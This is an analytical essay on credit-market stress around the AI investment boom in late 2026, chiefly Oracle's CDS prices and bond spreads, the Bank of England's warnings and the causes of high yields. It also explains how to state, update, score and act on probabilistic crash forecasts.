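AI shares fell again after the American midterm elections in early November, because investors expected tougher regulation from the Democrats who had won. In the week of 16 November, the companies in the Nasdaq Composite lost more than $4 trillion of market value, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Prices then partly recovered, but on 27 November the S&P 500 and Nasdaq were still on track for their worst November since 2008, according to Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher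 as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026). That comparison is weak evidence of a severe fall, because the S&P 500 had not lost even 1% in any November since 2008.

The recovery continued on 1 December, when the chipmaker AMD rose 8.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). The recovery ended on 4 December, after reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, fell 7.8%, and Oracle's shares reached their lowest level in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

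| Date | Oracle's five-year CDS, in basis points | Recent news |
|---|---:|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | 80 | Large technology companies begin borrowing heavily |
| 27 March 2026 | 198 | Eight weeks after Oracle's financing plan |
| 17 July 2026 | 198 | S&P's downgrade and the release of Kimi K3 |
| Late July 2026 | 212 | More worry about cheap Chinese models |
| 25 November 2026 | 356 | The November sell-off in AI shares |
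| 4 December 2026 | 385 | OpenAI's revenue falls short of its target |

The figure for 25 November comes from 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026). Data providers can differ by a few basis points, so the two prices of 198 are effectively the same. Most of the increase came after July.

Oracle's CDS rose by about 29 basis points between 25 November and 4 December, while the S&P 500 was almost unchanged, closing at 7,298 on 27 November and 7,297 on 4 December. Oracle's shares had already crashed by the 40% standard, losing more than half their value by early February 2026. Its CDS was still below 200 basis points then, so shareholders got little advance warning from the credit market.

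### Had the stress spread?

In November 2025 average credit spreads were near historic lows, though Oracle's were widening. A year later most of the visible strain was still among companies that depended on AI. On 4 December the S&P 500 lost 1.5%, but more of its shares rose than fell, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). House builders' shares rose because government bond yields had fallen. If investors had expected a general shortage of credit, those shares should have been among the first to fall.

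The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, also found that "spillovers across markets have been limited". It described some selling as self-reinforcing within individual markets, for example when hedge funds had to reduce their borrowing.

Serious trouble at Oracle would barely move an index's average spread. In July the company had about $117 billion of bonds in Bloomberg's index of safer American corporate bonds, more than any other company outside finance, but the whole index is worth roughly $8 trillion. If Oracle's spreads widened by 185 basis points and nobody else's moved, the average would rise by only about 3. A low average spread is therefore good evidence that most companies can still borrow cheaply, but not that the AI companies can.

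Oracle is so large that its problems could spread to other borrowers. If it lost its investment-grade status, some funds would have to sell its bonds, and the much smaller junk market would have to absorb one of its largest borrowers ever. With so much new debt to choose from, junk-bond buyers might then demand higher yields from unrelated companies too. One more cut by S&P might not be enough to move Oracle out of the investment-grade index, because the index uses the middle of three agencies' ratings.

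Some signs of strain had already appeared beyond Oracle and CoreWeave. CDS prices on stronger technology companies had crept up by July. In October several companies postponed going public, including Firmus, an Nvidia-backed Australian data centre operator. But these companies all depended on AI, so their difficulties don't show that lenders had become wary of borrowers in general.

### Why did Oracle's debt become so expensive?

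Higher government yields explain part of what Oracle had to pay to borrow, but its spread over government bonds also widened. On 4 December the yield on its bonds due in 2036 reached a record 8.91%, according to 信報財經新聞. The ten-year government yield ended the day at 5.02%, about 389 basis points lower. On 20 July the spread on an Oracle bond due in the same year had been about 205 basis points.

These figures also count against hedging as the main explanation. Over the same period, the CDS price rose by about 182 basis points and the bond spread by about 184. Hedging alone should have raised the CDS price more than the bond spread. The comparison is rough because the record yield and the government yield may come from different times of day.

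Paul Kedrosky, who offered the hedging explanation to Axios in late 2025, said then that a much higher CDS price would be a sign of real worry. The price has since roughly tripled, but some buyers may be worried about AI in general rather than Oracle. Bloomberg Law's *A Hedge Against AI Crash Emerges as Oracle CDS Market Explodes* (2025) described the Oracle contract as traders' favourite way both to hedge against the AI boom and to bet on its failure, so a high price may partly reflect fears about companies that are harder to bet against.

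New supply is a better explanation, but investors may already have expected it before Oracle's CDS rose. In February, Bank of America's analysts said investors already expected the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, to issue up to $300 billion of bonds in 2026. By late November the Bank of England put the year's total for their AI-related bonds at just over $305 billion, according to Dow Jones. If the two counts cover similar bonds, supply was about as large as investors had expected, yet Oracle's CDS still nearly doubled after March. Borrowing by smaller companies and the prospect of even larger bond sales in 2027 may have surprised investors more.

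Doubts about AI earnings fit the daily movements best. On 4 December government yields fell, and the main news about Oracle concerned its largest customer, OpenAI. Oracle's CDS rose by 21 basis points, and the yield on its bonds due in 2031 reached 8.47%, according to BriefTea. The price of its CDS had also jumped in July, after the release of a rival to OpenAI's models. The supply of bonds still matters, because disappointing news from OpenAI does more damage to a company that has borrowed more in the expectation of being paid.

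### Why did government yields rise?

The yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly passed 5.3% in October. The economist Robin Brooks thinks the main cause was the government's large deficits, which made investors want more compensation for holding its debt for a long time. Others blame borrowing by AI companies, which compete with the government for savings.

Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, treated the sell-off after the midterm elections as a natural experiment. If demand for money to build data centres had been pushing up long-term yields, and investors now expected fewer data centres, those yields should have fallen. Brooks looked at the "10y10y forward", the yield that bond prices imply for a ten-year loan starting in ten years. For example, if the ten-year yield is 5% and the twenty-year yield is 5.5%, the forward yield is about 6%, because the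 two decades must average 5.5%. The forward yield did not fall in the week of the sell-off.

Brooks also cited a jobs report published on 6 November, which showed that employers had added 165,000 jobs when forecasters expected 70,000. The two-year yield rose by 5 basis points, somewhat more than it usually does after a surprise of that size. If American growth depended heavily on AI, the AI scare might have weakened that reaction. But this is only one observation, and yields often react more or less than usual to a jobs report.

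The sell-off also does not isolate the effect of AI, because the election could have changed what investors expected about taxes and government spending as well as AI. And a bad week for AI shares might not change how much companies planned to spend over the next ten years. The Bank of England thinks AI investment "may be contributing to" higher inflation-adjusted interest rates around the world, and the evidence from that week is too weak to rule this out.

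Brooks's stronger argument is that, relative to the economy, companies were borrowing much less beyond their own savings than during the technology boom around 2000, while the government was borrowing unusually heavily. The hyperscalers issued $305 billion of AI bonds, compared with a federal deficit of nearly $2 trillion a year. AI borrowing could have pushed yields up somewhat, but it is hard to see how it could have been the main cause.

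A third explanation is energy prices and central bank policy. War with Iran had disrupted oil supplies, and Brent crude cost about $92 a barrel on 4 December. American inflation had risen further in October. Futures prices implied a 95% or so chance that the Federal Reserve would raise rates on 9 December, and two more rises in 2027. The two-year government yield was 4.8%, only 0.22 percentage points below the ten-year yield. Expected short-term rates must account for much of the two-year yield, since lenders who will be repaid in two years have little reason to worry about deficits in the 2030s.

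The Bank of England attributed the rise in British yields mainly to higher expected policy rates, because of energy prices and resilient growth, and less to the term premium. It thought worries about public debt and politics mattered more in some other countries, especially France. This does not contradict Brooks, who was writing about much longer American loans. A ten-year American yield of 5.02% includes a term premium of about one point if investors expect short-term rates to average 4% over the ten years, but only about a quarter of a point if they expect an average of 4.75%. Nobody can observe those expectations directly, so economists can disagree about how much deficits matter even when they look at the same yield.

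The cause of high yields matters for AI shares. If energy prices fall and central banks cut rates, data centres will become cheaper to finance. But if investors are worried about public debt, yields could stay high even after a fall in AI spending weakens the economy.

### The Bank of England's warning

In its November report, the Bank of England paid more attention to the links between AI companies and their lenders than it had in its October 2025 warning, which was mainly about expensive shares and the possibility of a sharp correction. The Bank said that recent developments "heighten the risk that multiple vulnerabilities crystallise simultaneously", meaning that several weak parts of the financial system might fail at the same time. It did not give a probability or a date for this.

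Part of its concern was that AI companies' finances had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Suppose Nvidia invests in OpenAI, OpenAI pays Oracle for computing, and Oracle uses the money to buy Nvidia's chips. The same dollar helps all three companies grow. If OpenAI's own customers then spend less than expected, all three may suffer, and a lender that has spread its money among them is less safe than it thought.

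Some of the debt is also hard to see. A technology company can set up a separate company to build and own a data centre, then promise to rent it. That promise lets the separate company borrow the money, and the loan may not appear on the technology company's balance sheet. Dow Jones reported that the Bank of England estimated the hyperscalers' combined debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4 trillion.

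The report's evidence on present conditions was more reassuring. British government bonds were still easy to trade, hedge funds had slightly reduced one kind of borrowing since July, and the country's banks were resilient. The warning could still be right, because links between companies can go unnoticed until one of them fails. But it rests on a judgement about how losses would spread, since few had spread so far.

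### Can AI companies earn enough?

OpenAI's revenue is the best single piece of evidence for both sides. Lichtenberg and Roytburg put it at about $20 billion in February 2026, and by November the yearly rate had more than doubled to about $50 billion. Few companies of any size have grown so quickly, but OpenAI still missed its target, which must have been about $62 billion. Oracle had said that shortages of workers and equipment were delaying its data centres, which suggests that a lack of customers was not holding it back.

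Most of the large borrowers could also survive if their AI investments did poorly. In July, analysts at the rating agency Moody's wrote that "credit metrics are still very strong for most of these companies", according to Axios. Alphabet and Microsoft make large profits from other businesses and could pay their lenders even if their AI projects earned much less than they hoped. AI spending has also supported the wider economy, and companies outside technology were generally reporting good profits in December.

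The main argument against the boom is the size of the spending commitments. In February OpenAI had obligations of more than $1 trillion. Paying Oracle $300 billion evenly over five years would take $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's entire revenue at the November rate, and it would also have to pay its staff and other suppliers. OpenAI can cover the difference for a while by raising money from investors, but they will be less willing to invest if growth has stopped. Two flat months are too few to show that it has.

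In February, Oracle had nearly $250 billion of data-centre lease commitments lasting 15 to 20 years, and it expected to rent out many of the data centres for shorter periods. If it leases a data centre for 15 years at $100 million a year and its customer signs up for five, Oracle owes $1 billion in rent over the last ten years with no guaranteed income to cover it. Cheaper AI models could make this worse by lowering the price the next customer will pay, though they could also attract enough new users to raise demand for computing.

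The cost is affecting stronger companies too. In July, Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004, meaning it spent more on operations and investments than it took in. Earlier in the year, Microsoft's shares fell 12% after it disclosed that 45% of its future cloud growth depended on OpenAI.

The bond market can't show whether AI will be profitable. Alphabet's lenders will be repaid if its other businesses do well, so the low price of insuring the debt of a company like Alphabet is poor evidence that AI will make money. The high price of insuring Oracle's debt is better evidence of doubt about AI, but it also reflects how much Oracle had borrowed and how heavily it relied on one customer.

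### Does the AI boom meet the historical tests?

In the test by Greenwood, Shleifer and You, an industry has a run-up when its shares have at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. On 4 December 2026 the S&P 500 was about 20% higher than two years earlier, or about 22% including dividends, so an industry needed a return of about 122% to qualify. Technology shares as a whole fell far short, with the Nasdaq Composite up about 23%. Oracle's shares were at a three-year low, so they did not meet the threshold either.

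Chipmakers are more likely to have qualified. The SOX index of semiconductor companies was about 5,000 in early December 2024, so it would need to be about 11,000 two years later to pass the test. This check is approximate, because Greenwood and colleagues used broader industries and included dividends. An industry counts from the first month it qualifies, so if chip shares passed at any time in 2026, a later fall would not cancel the warning. The two-year period in which about half of such American run-ups crashed would still not be over. Those odds do not apply to software or cloud companies that never had the run-up.

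The red-zone test assesses a whole country's risk of a financial crisis. It requires fast growth over three years in both share prices and business debt. The United States easily meets the share-price condition, which has a threshold of about 30%. The S&P 500 rose by about 60% in the three years to 4 December, or roughly 45% after inflation.

The debt condition is much harder to meet. Business debt has to rise by about 9 percentage points of GDP. Suppose it starts at 75% of GDP, roughly the US level, and GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. After three years the old debt is only 65% of the larger GDP, so companies must add debt worth 19% of GDP to reach 84%. In a $32 trillion economy, that is about $6 trillion. Goldman Sachs counted about $0.8 trillion of AI-related bonds and loans for 2025 and the first part of 2026, including borrowing outside the United States.

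AI borrowing alone is therefore far too small to put the country in the red zone. Other companies would also have to be borrowing heavily, and Brooks' comparison with the boom around 2000 suggests that they were not. In past cases where only share prices had grown quickly, a financial crisis followed within three years about 12% of the time, far less often than in the red zone.

Off-balance-sheet commitments make the 12% less certain. The hyperscalers' $4 trillion of debts and commitments equals about an eighth of American GDP, and official debt figures leave out some of it. Adding all of it to business debt would be unfair, because the historical thresholds don't include similar promises in earlier booms, and some of the commitments are more than three years old. But if lenders have financed many data centres because of these promises, the official figures will understate how much the boom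 depends on debt.

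## How should raised risk be turned into a forecast and a decision?

By December 2026 lenders were charging Oracle and CoreWeave far more than a year earlier, and chipmakers' shares may have risen fast enough to put the industry among those that crash about half the time. To act on this, an investor needs to know not only that the risk has risen, but also roughly how likely a crash is and what it would cost to prepare for one.

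### What a checkable forecast needs

A checkable forecast has an event, a size, a deadline and a probability. "Technology shares will fall" names an event, but a fall of 1% tomorrow would make it true. "Technology shares will fall by at least 40%" adds a size, but without a deadline nobody can show it was wrong. The probability shows how sure the forecaster is, and lets others check whether events the forecaster called 30% likely happened about 30% of the time.

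A crash forecast should name the index, specify which peak counts and measure the fall at closing prices. Suppose a crash is defined as a 40% fall and the index peaks at 7,500, so the threshold is 4,500. One afternoon the index touches 4,480 but closes at 4,510. Without the closing-price rule, the forecaster could say that the crash had come and critics could say that it hadn't.

Forecasters often avoid giving a probability by saying "could". "Shares could fall 40%" is true whether the chance is 2% or 60%, but an investor should treat the two cases very differently.

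### How often shares fall

A forecast with a size and a deadline is still not very informative if the event happens in most years anyway. *This is Normal*, from the investment blog A Wealth of Common Sense, gives the largest fall from a peak in the shares of large American companies within each calendar year from 1928 to 2021. The calculation in the last column below treats each year as independent of the others.

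| Largest fall within the year | Years out of 94 | Share of years | Chance of at least one such year in five |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More than 10% | 59 | 63% | 99% |
| More than 20% | 24 | 26% | 77% |
| More than 30% | 10 | 11% | 43% |
| More than 40% | 6 | 6% | 28% |

Someone who knows nothing about bonds or bubbles can predict a correction every January and usually be right by December. Without a deadline, the prediction is almost certain to come true within five years. Ned Davis Research's *Stock market corrections are normal* (2023) counts individual falls rather than years with a fall, and finds that falls of at least 10% happen 1.1 times a year on average and falls of at least 20% happen 0.3 times. If falls came at random at those rates, 67% of years would contain at least one of the smaller falls and 26% at least one of the larger, which is close to the figures in the table.

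The table misses some crashes, because a fall that continues past New Year counts as two smaller ones. A fall of 25% by December followed by another 25% the next year is a total fall of 44%. But bad years tend to cluster. Five of the ten worst falls came between 1929 and 1937, so most five-year periods were safer than the last column indicates.

The measured frequency of large falls also depends on the period chosen. According to the blog's *The Probability of Loss in the Stock Market* (2026), every year from 1928 to 1950 had a fall of at least 10%. Without those 23 years, the share of years with such a fall drops from 63% to about half.

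Investors can make money in a year that includes a correction. In 2025 the S&P 500 fell about 19% from its peak and still finished the year almost 18% higher. *It Happened Again* (2026), on the same blog, counts 21 years since 1990 with a fall of at least 10%, and only 7 of them ended with a loss. Even for someone who correctly forecast a correction, the forecast would usually have been a poor reason to stay out of shares for the year.

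### Updating the chance of a crash

Crashes are rare enough that a forecast of one is informative. The forecast starts from the base rate, which for American industries was a 14% chance of a crash in any two-year period. Updating it with Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability given new evidence, requires knowing how often a warning signal appears before crashes and how often it appears when no crash follows.

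Suppose stress in an industry's bonds appears before 70% of crashes and in 25% of other periods. Both rates are assumptions to show the method, because crashes are too rare for anyone to measure the real rates well.

In 1,000 two-year periods there would be 140 crashes, and the signal would appear before 98 of them. It would also appear in 215 of the 860 periods without a crash. The chance of a crash after a signal is therefore

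(0.14 × 0.70)/(0.14 × 0.70 + 0.86 × 0.25) = 98/313 = 31%

After the signal, a crash is more than twice as likely as usual, but more than two-thirds of signals are still false alarms. Periods without a crash are about six times as common as periods with one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms.

The calculation also gives a 6% chance of a crash when there is no signal (42 out of 687). A forecaster who raises the estimate when bonds are under stress should therefore lower it when they are calm.

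For an industry that has just had a very large run-up, the historical chance of a crash was 53%. With the same assumed rates, the signal raises this to

(0.53 × 0.70)/(0.53 × 0.70 + 0.47 × 0.25) = 76%

The answers depend heavily on the assumptions:

| Signal appears before crashes | Signal appears in other periods | Chance of a crash, starting from 14% | Starting from 53% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 25% | 31% | 76% |
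| 90% | 25% | 37% | 80% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 69% |
| 70% | 10% | 53% | 89% |
| 70% | 40% | 22% | 66% |
| 70% | 70% | 14% | 53% |

When crashes are rare, reducing false alarms improves a forecast more than catching more crashes does. Even a signal that appeared before every crash would raise the chance of a crash from 14% to only 39% if it also appeared in a quarter of other periods. Commentators who point out that spreads widened before 2008 are giving evidence about how often spreads widen before crashes, but how often they widen at other times usually matters more.

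### When two warnings overlap

The 76% is too high if the signal and the run-up carry the same information. They may well overlap, because volatile shares and heavy bond sales are common in booms and both tend to widen spreads. Stress might then be common after run-ups whether or not they end in a crash.

The forecast should use the signal's rates among run-ups only. If the signal appeared in 80% of the run-ups that crash and 60% of those that don't, seeing it would raise the chance of a crash from 53% to only 60%. If it were equally common in both groups, the chance would stay at 53%.

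Warnings can also reinforce each other. The business red zone combines fast growth in share prices with fast growth in business debt. If these had been independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule would have put the chance of a financial crisis at about 30% for countries with both, but the actual figure was 45%. Multiplying the effects of two warnings can therefore make a forecast too high or too low, and only data on cases with both warnings can show which.

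### Scoring forecasts

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that about 30% of the events given a 30% chance occur. The usual way to score such forecasts comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common form, the Brier score is

B = (1/n) × Σ(pᵢ − xᵢ)²

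where pᵢ is the probability given in forecast i, xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and n is the number of forecasts. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst possible.

Suppose several forecasters each give the chance of a crash on ten separate occasions, and a crash follows three times:

| Forecast every time | Score when a crash comes | Score when it doesn't | Average over the ten |
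|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

A forecaster who believes the chance is 30% can expect the best score overall by saying 30%, although that forecast never looks impressive on any single occasion. Saying 60% instead would worsen the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30. When no recession came by October 2023, Bloomberg's forecast of 100% scored 1, while a forecast of 71% would have scored 0.50.

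Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who always gave an industry a 14% chance of a crash would be well calibrated, but could never say when the risk was higher than usual. That forecaster's average score would be about 0.120. A forecaster who said 31% after a stress signal and 6% otherwise would score about 0.107 if the assumed rates were right. So a signal that more than doubles the risk improves the score by only about 11%, and it would take a long record to distinguish that improvement from luck.

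### People who called a crash

The forecaster who always said 100% had a perfect score on the three occasions when a crash came. Newspapers mostly look at forecasting records after a disaster, when such forecasters look best. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) lists headlines from after the 2008 financial crisis that celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. The paper points out that if people judge forecasts only after catastrophes, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who know this have a reason to exaggerate.

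Lerch and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 10,000 simulated outcomes, most of them between −1 and 1. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and a second added 2.5 to each of those forecasts. Over all the outcomes, the average error was 0.64 for the first forecaster and 2.51 for the second. But for the highest 5% of outcomes, the second forecaster had the smaller average error, 1.16 compared with 1.35.

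Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Part of their evidence came from interest-rate and inflation forecasts that economists gave the *Wall Street Journal* every quarter for three years, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes, with six, had the worst overall record. Denrell (2013) reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that this analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

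Denrell also describes the economist Sung Won Sohn, who correctly expected high inflation when most forecasters didn't. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous rounds, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

This is probably because extreme events are rare, so someone who weighs all the evidence will seldom predict one. People who overreact to a single striking signal predict them more often, as Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 forecasters predict a crash every year, and that each of the other 900 has a 5% chance of predicting any given crash. When a crash comes, all 100 constant predictors and about 45 of the others will have predicted it, so the constant predictors make up 10% of all forecasters but about 69% of those who were right.

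Someone famous for calling one crash deserves little extra trust the next time. Readers can judge that person's skill by looking at all their dated forecasts, including the forgotten ones. Denrell thinks even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be luck than skill.

The record of the fund manager John Hussman shows how costly it can be to follow such a person. He protected his fund before the 2008 crisis and so avoided heavy losses. In 2010, according to Klement's *Against Cassandras*, he became convinced that American shares were again too expensive. Over the more than two decades from its start to early 2023, the fund returned 0.99% a year, compared with 6.54% for the S&P 500. Hussman had chosen shares well, but the cost of the protection more than cancelled out the benefit.

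Some bold forecasters may still be good despite these findings. The professional forecasts Denrell and Fang studied covered only a few years and did not concern share-price crashes. Average error also treats all mistakes alike. An analyst who correctly predicts six unusual events might be useful to someone who would be ruined by missing one, even if the analyst's other forecasts are poor.

### When to pay for protection

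If the chance of a crash is 31%, there probably won't be one. An investor may still have reason to protect against it, just as a homeowner insures a house that probably won't burn down. The decision depends on the chance of a crash, what protection costs, and how much it would save.

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, which Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, explain with examples such as whether to evacuate a city before a hurricane. Let C be the cost of protection, L the loss it would prevent and p the probability of the event. Protection costs C whatever happens, while going without it costs p × L on average. It is therefore worth paying for protection when

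p > C/L

Suppose an investor has $100 in an industry's shares. A crash would cost $40 without protection and $10 with it, so protection would save $30. If protection costs $5, it is worth buying when the chance of a crash is above 5/30, or about 17%. At the base rate of 14%, going without it loses $4.20 on average, which is less than the $5 price. If a stress signal raises the chance to about 31%, the average loss rises to about $9, so the investor should buy protection. That is the right decision even though, about 69% of the time, the crash won't come and the $5 will seem wasted.

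People who agree about the probability can therefore have good reasons to act differently. A small company that sells cooling equipment to data centres might be able to avoid a $20 million loss by spending $1 million on finding other customers. Its threshold is 5%, so it should act even at the base rate. An investor considering protection that costs $5 and would prevent $15 of losses has a threshold of 33%, and should not buy it even after the signal.

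### Is protection too expensive?

The main objection is that crashes are rare and investors have to keep paying for protection. They often buy put options, which give them the right to sell shares at a fixed price for a limited time. Klement compared holding the S&P 500 alone with holding it and buying new put options every month or every quarter. From 2004, the index returned 9.2% a year without protection, 6.6% with monthly options and 7.0% with quarterly ones. Over 19 years, those rates would turn $100 into about $530, $340 and $360. An investor who started buying options in early 2020, just before the pandemic crash, would have lost the whole advantage by mid-2021.

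This is strong evidence against buying protection all the time. But the cost-loss rule recommends it only when the risk is high enough. With the assumed rates from the Bayesian example, the average costs over a two-year period are:

| Policy | Average cost per $100 of shares |
|---|---:|
| Never buy protection | $4.20 |
| Always buy protection | $5.00 |
| Buy it only after a stress signal | $2.83 |
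| Buy it only before actual crashes | $0.70 |

Always buying protection is the worst policy, and buying it only after a signal is the best one that anyone can follow. The signal doesn't have to be very accurate. Following it would still save money on average as long as it appeared in fewer than about 57% of the periods without a crash.

A more serious problem is that protection tends to become expensive just when the signal appears. The table uses a fixed price of $5. If other investors see the same stress and the price rises above $9.39, protection is no longer worth buying after a signal at a 31% chance of a crash. *AI Investors Are Racing to Get Insurance on the Biggest Market Bet* (Hindustan Times, November 2026) reported that investors, traders and even technology executives were looking for protection against a fall in AI shares. Investors who bought late may have paid a price that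 already reflected the risk.

Investors can also limit losses by holding fewer shares instead of buying put options. Alpha Architect's *Pathetic Protection* summarises research by Roni Israelov comparing the two approaches. For the same average return, holding fewer shares usually led to smaller falls from peak to trough. One reason is that an option protects an investor only until it expires, so the result depends on when the fall happens. AQR's *Portfolio Protection?* (2020) similarly found that options can work well in a short crash but become less effective over longer periods. However, an investor who sells some shares gives up part of any further gains.

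The simple rule minimises the average loss, but an investor who cares more about avoiding a disaster may have reason to buy more protection than it recommends. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, studied an example with 30 occasions, each with a one-in-thirty chance of a harmful event, and protection that cost a tenth of the loss. The average total loss was lowest when the warning system gave a false alarm on 8% of the occasions without an event. A false-alarm rate of 23% was best for keeping very large total losses as small as possible.

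So people who couldn't recover from a crash can reasonably accept more false alarms. But Stephenson's example assumes that the occasions are independent, whereas market falls tend to cluster and an investor may live through only a few crashes. Stephenson also found that a warning system for extremely rare events beats doing nothing, on average, only if it warns much less often than the events occur. The argument therefore supports extra caution after a warning better than it supports permanent protection.

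The experience of the California pension fund CalPERS shows how hard it is to judge these decisions afterwards. In October 2019 CalPERS decided to end a crash-protection programme because of the cost. When markets crashed in March 2020, it missed a payout of more than $1 billion, according to Institutional Investor's *The Inside Story of CalPERS Untimely Tail Hedge Unwind*. Its investment chief, Ben Meng, warned against "resulting bias", or judging a decision by its result. CalPERS also said that its chosen alternatives had offset $11 billion of losses that March, according to Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb’s*.

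Meng was right that one crash can't show whether the decision was a mistake. That depends on what the protection cost in 2019, how much it would have saved and how likely a crash seemed then. Universa, one of the firms that had provided the protection, argued that investors should judge it by its effect on the growth of the whole portfolio, rather than treating it as a fee. Universa had an interest in saying so, but the point is sound, because a fair assessment counts both the payout in a crash and the cost in all the years without one.

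### Rewriting an overconfident headline

In its summary, Wilkins' *New Analysis Finds Signs the AI Bubble Is About to Blow* (Futurism, 26 October 2026) quotes an OpenMarkets report that calls the bubble "unique in recent history in its size, scope, and risk". A bubble can be unusually large and risky without being about to burst. Nine days earlier, Ma's *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* (2026) reported that Wall Street was divided over similar warnings. One person Ma quoted didn't know whether the breaking point had come or was another 25 or 50 basis points away.

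To turn the headline into a forecast, someone has to replace each vague part:

| Wording in the headline | Replacement |
|---|---|
| "the AI bubble" | The Nasdaq Composite index, at closing prices |
| "blow" | A fall of at least 40% from its highest close since 26 October 2026 |
| "about to" | By 26 October 2028 |
| "signs" | A probability of about 20% |

The Nasdaq is an imperfect measure of AI shares, but anyone can look it up. A narrower index of chipmakers would track the boom more closely, and a forecast based on it would likely need a higher probability.

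The 20% forecast starts from the 14% base rate because the Nasdaq had not risen nearly fast enough to count as a run-up. The assumed rates for the stress signal would raise this to 31%. But wider credit spreads have often been followed by rising share prices, so a higher rate of false alarms seems more realistic. If the signal appears in 40% of periods without a crash, the probability is 22%. The Nasdaq also covers many industries, which makes it somewhat safer than a single one, so 20% is a reasonable round number. Another forecaster could defend 15% or 30% by choosing different rates, and readers could see which rates the two disagreed on.

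The rewritten headline might be "Credit stress raises chance of a 40% Nasdaq fall by October 2028 to about one in five". Readers can check this forecast and use it. Its Brier score will be 0.64 if the crash comes and 0.04 if it doesn't. If the risk is spread evenly over the two years and no crash has come by October 2027, the probability should fall to about 11% for the remaining year.

If the chance of a $30 loss is 20%, an investor who can prevent it for $5 should buy the protection, because it is worth buying whenever that chance is above about 17% ($5 divided by $30). If the price of protection has already risen to $7, the threshold is about 23%, so a 20% chance is too low to justify buying.
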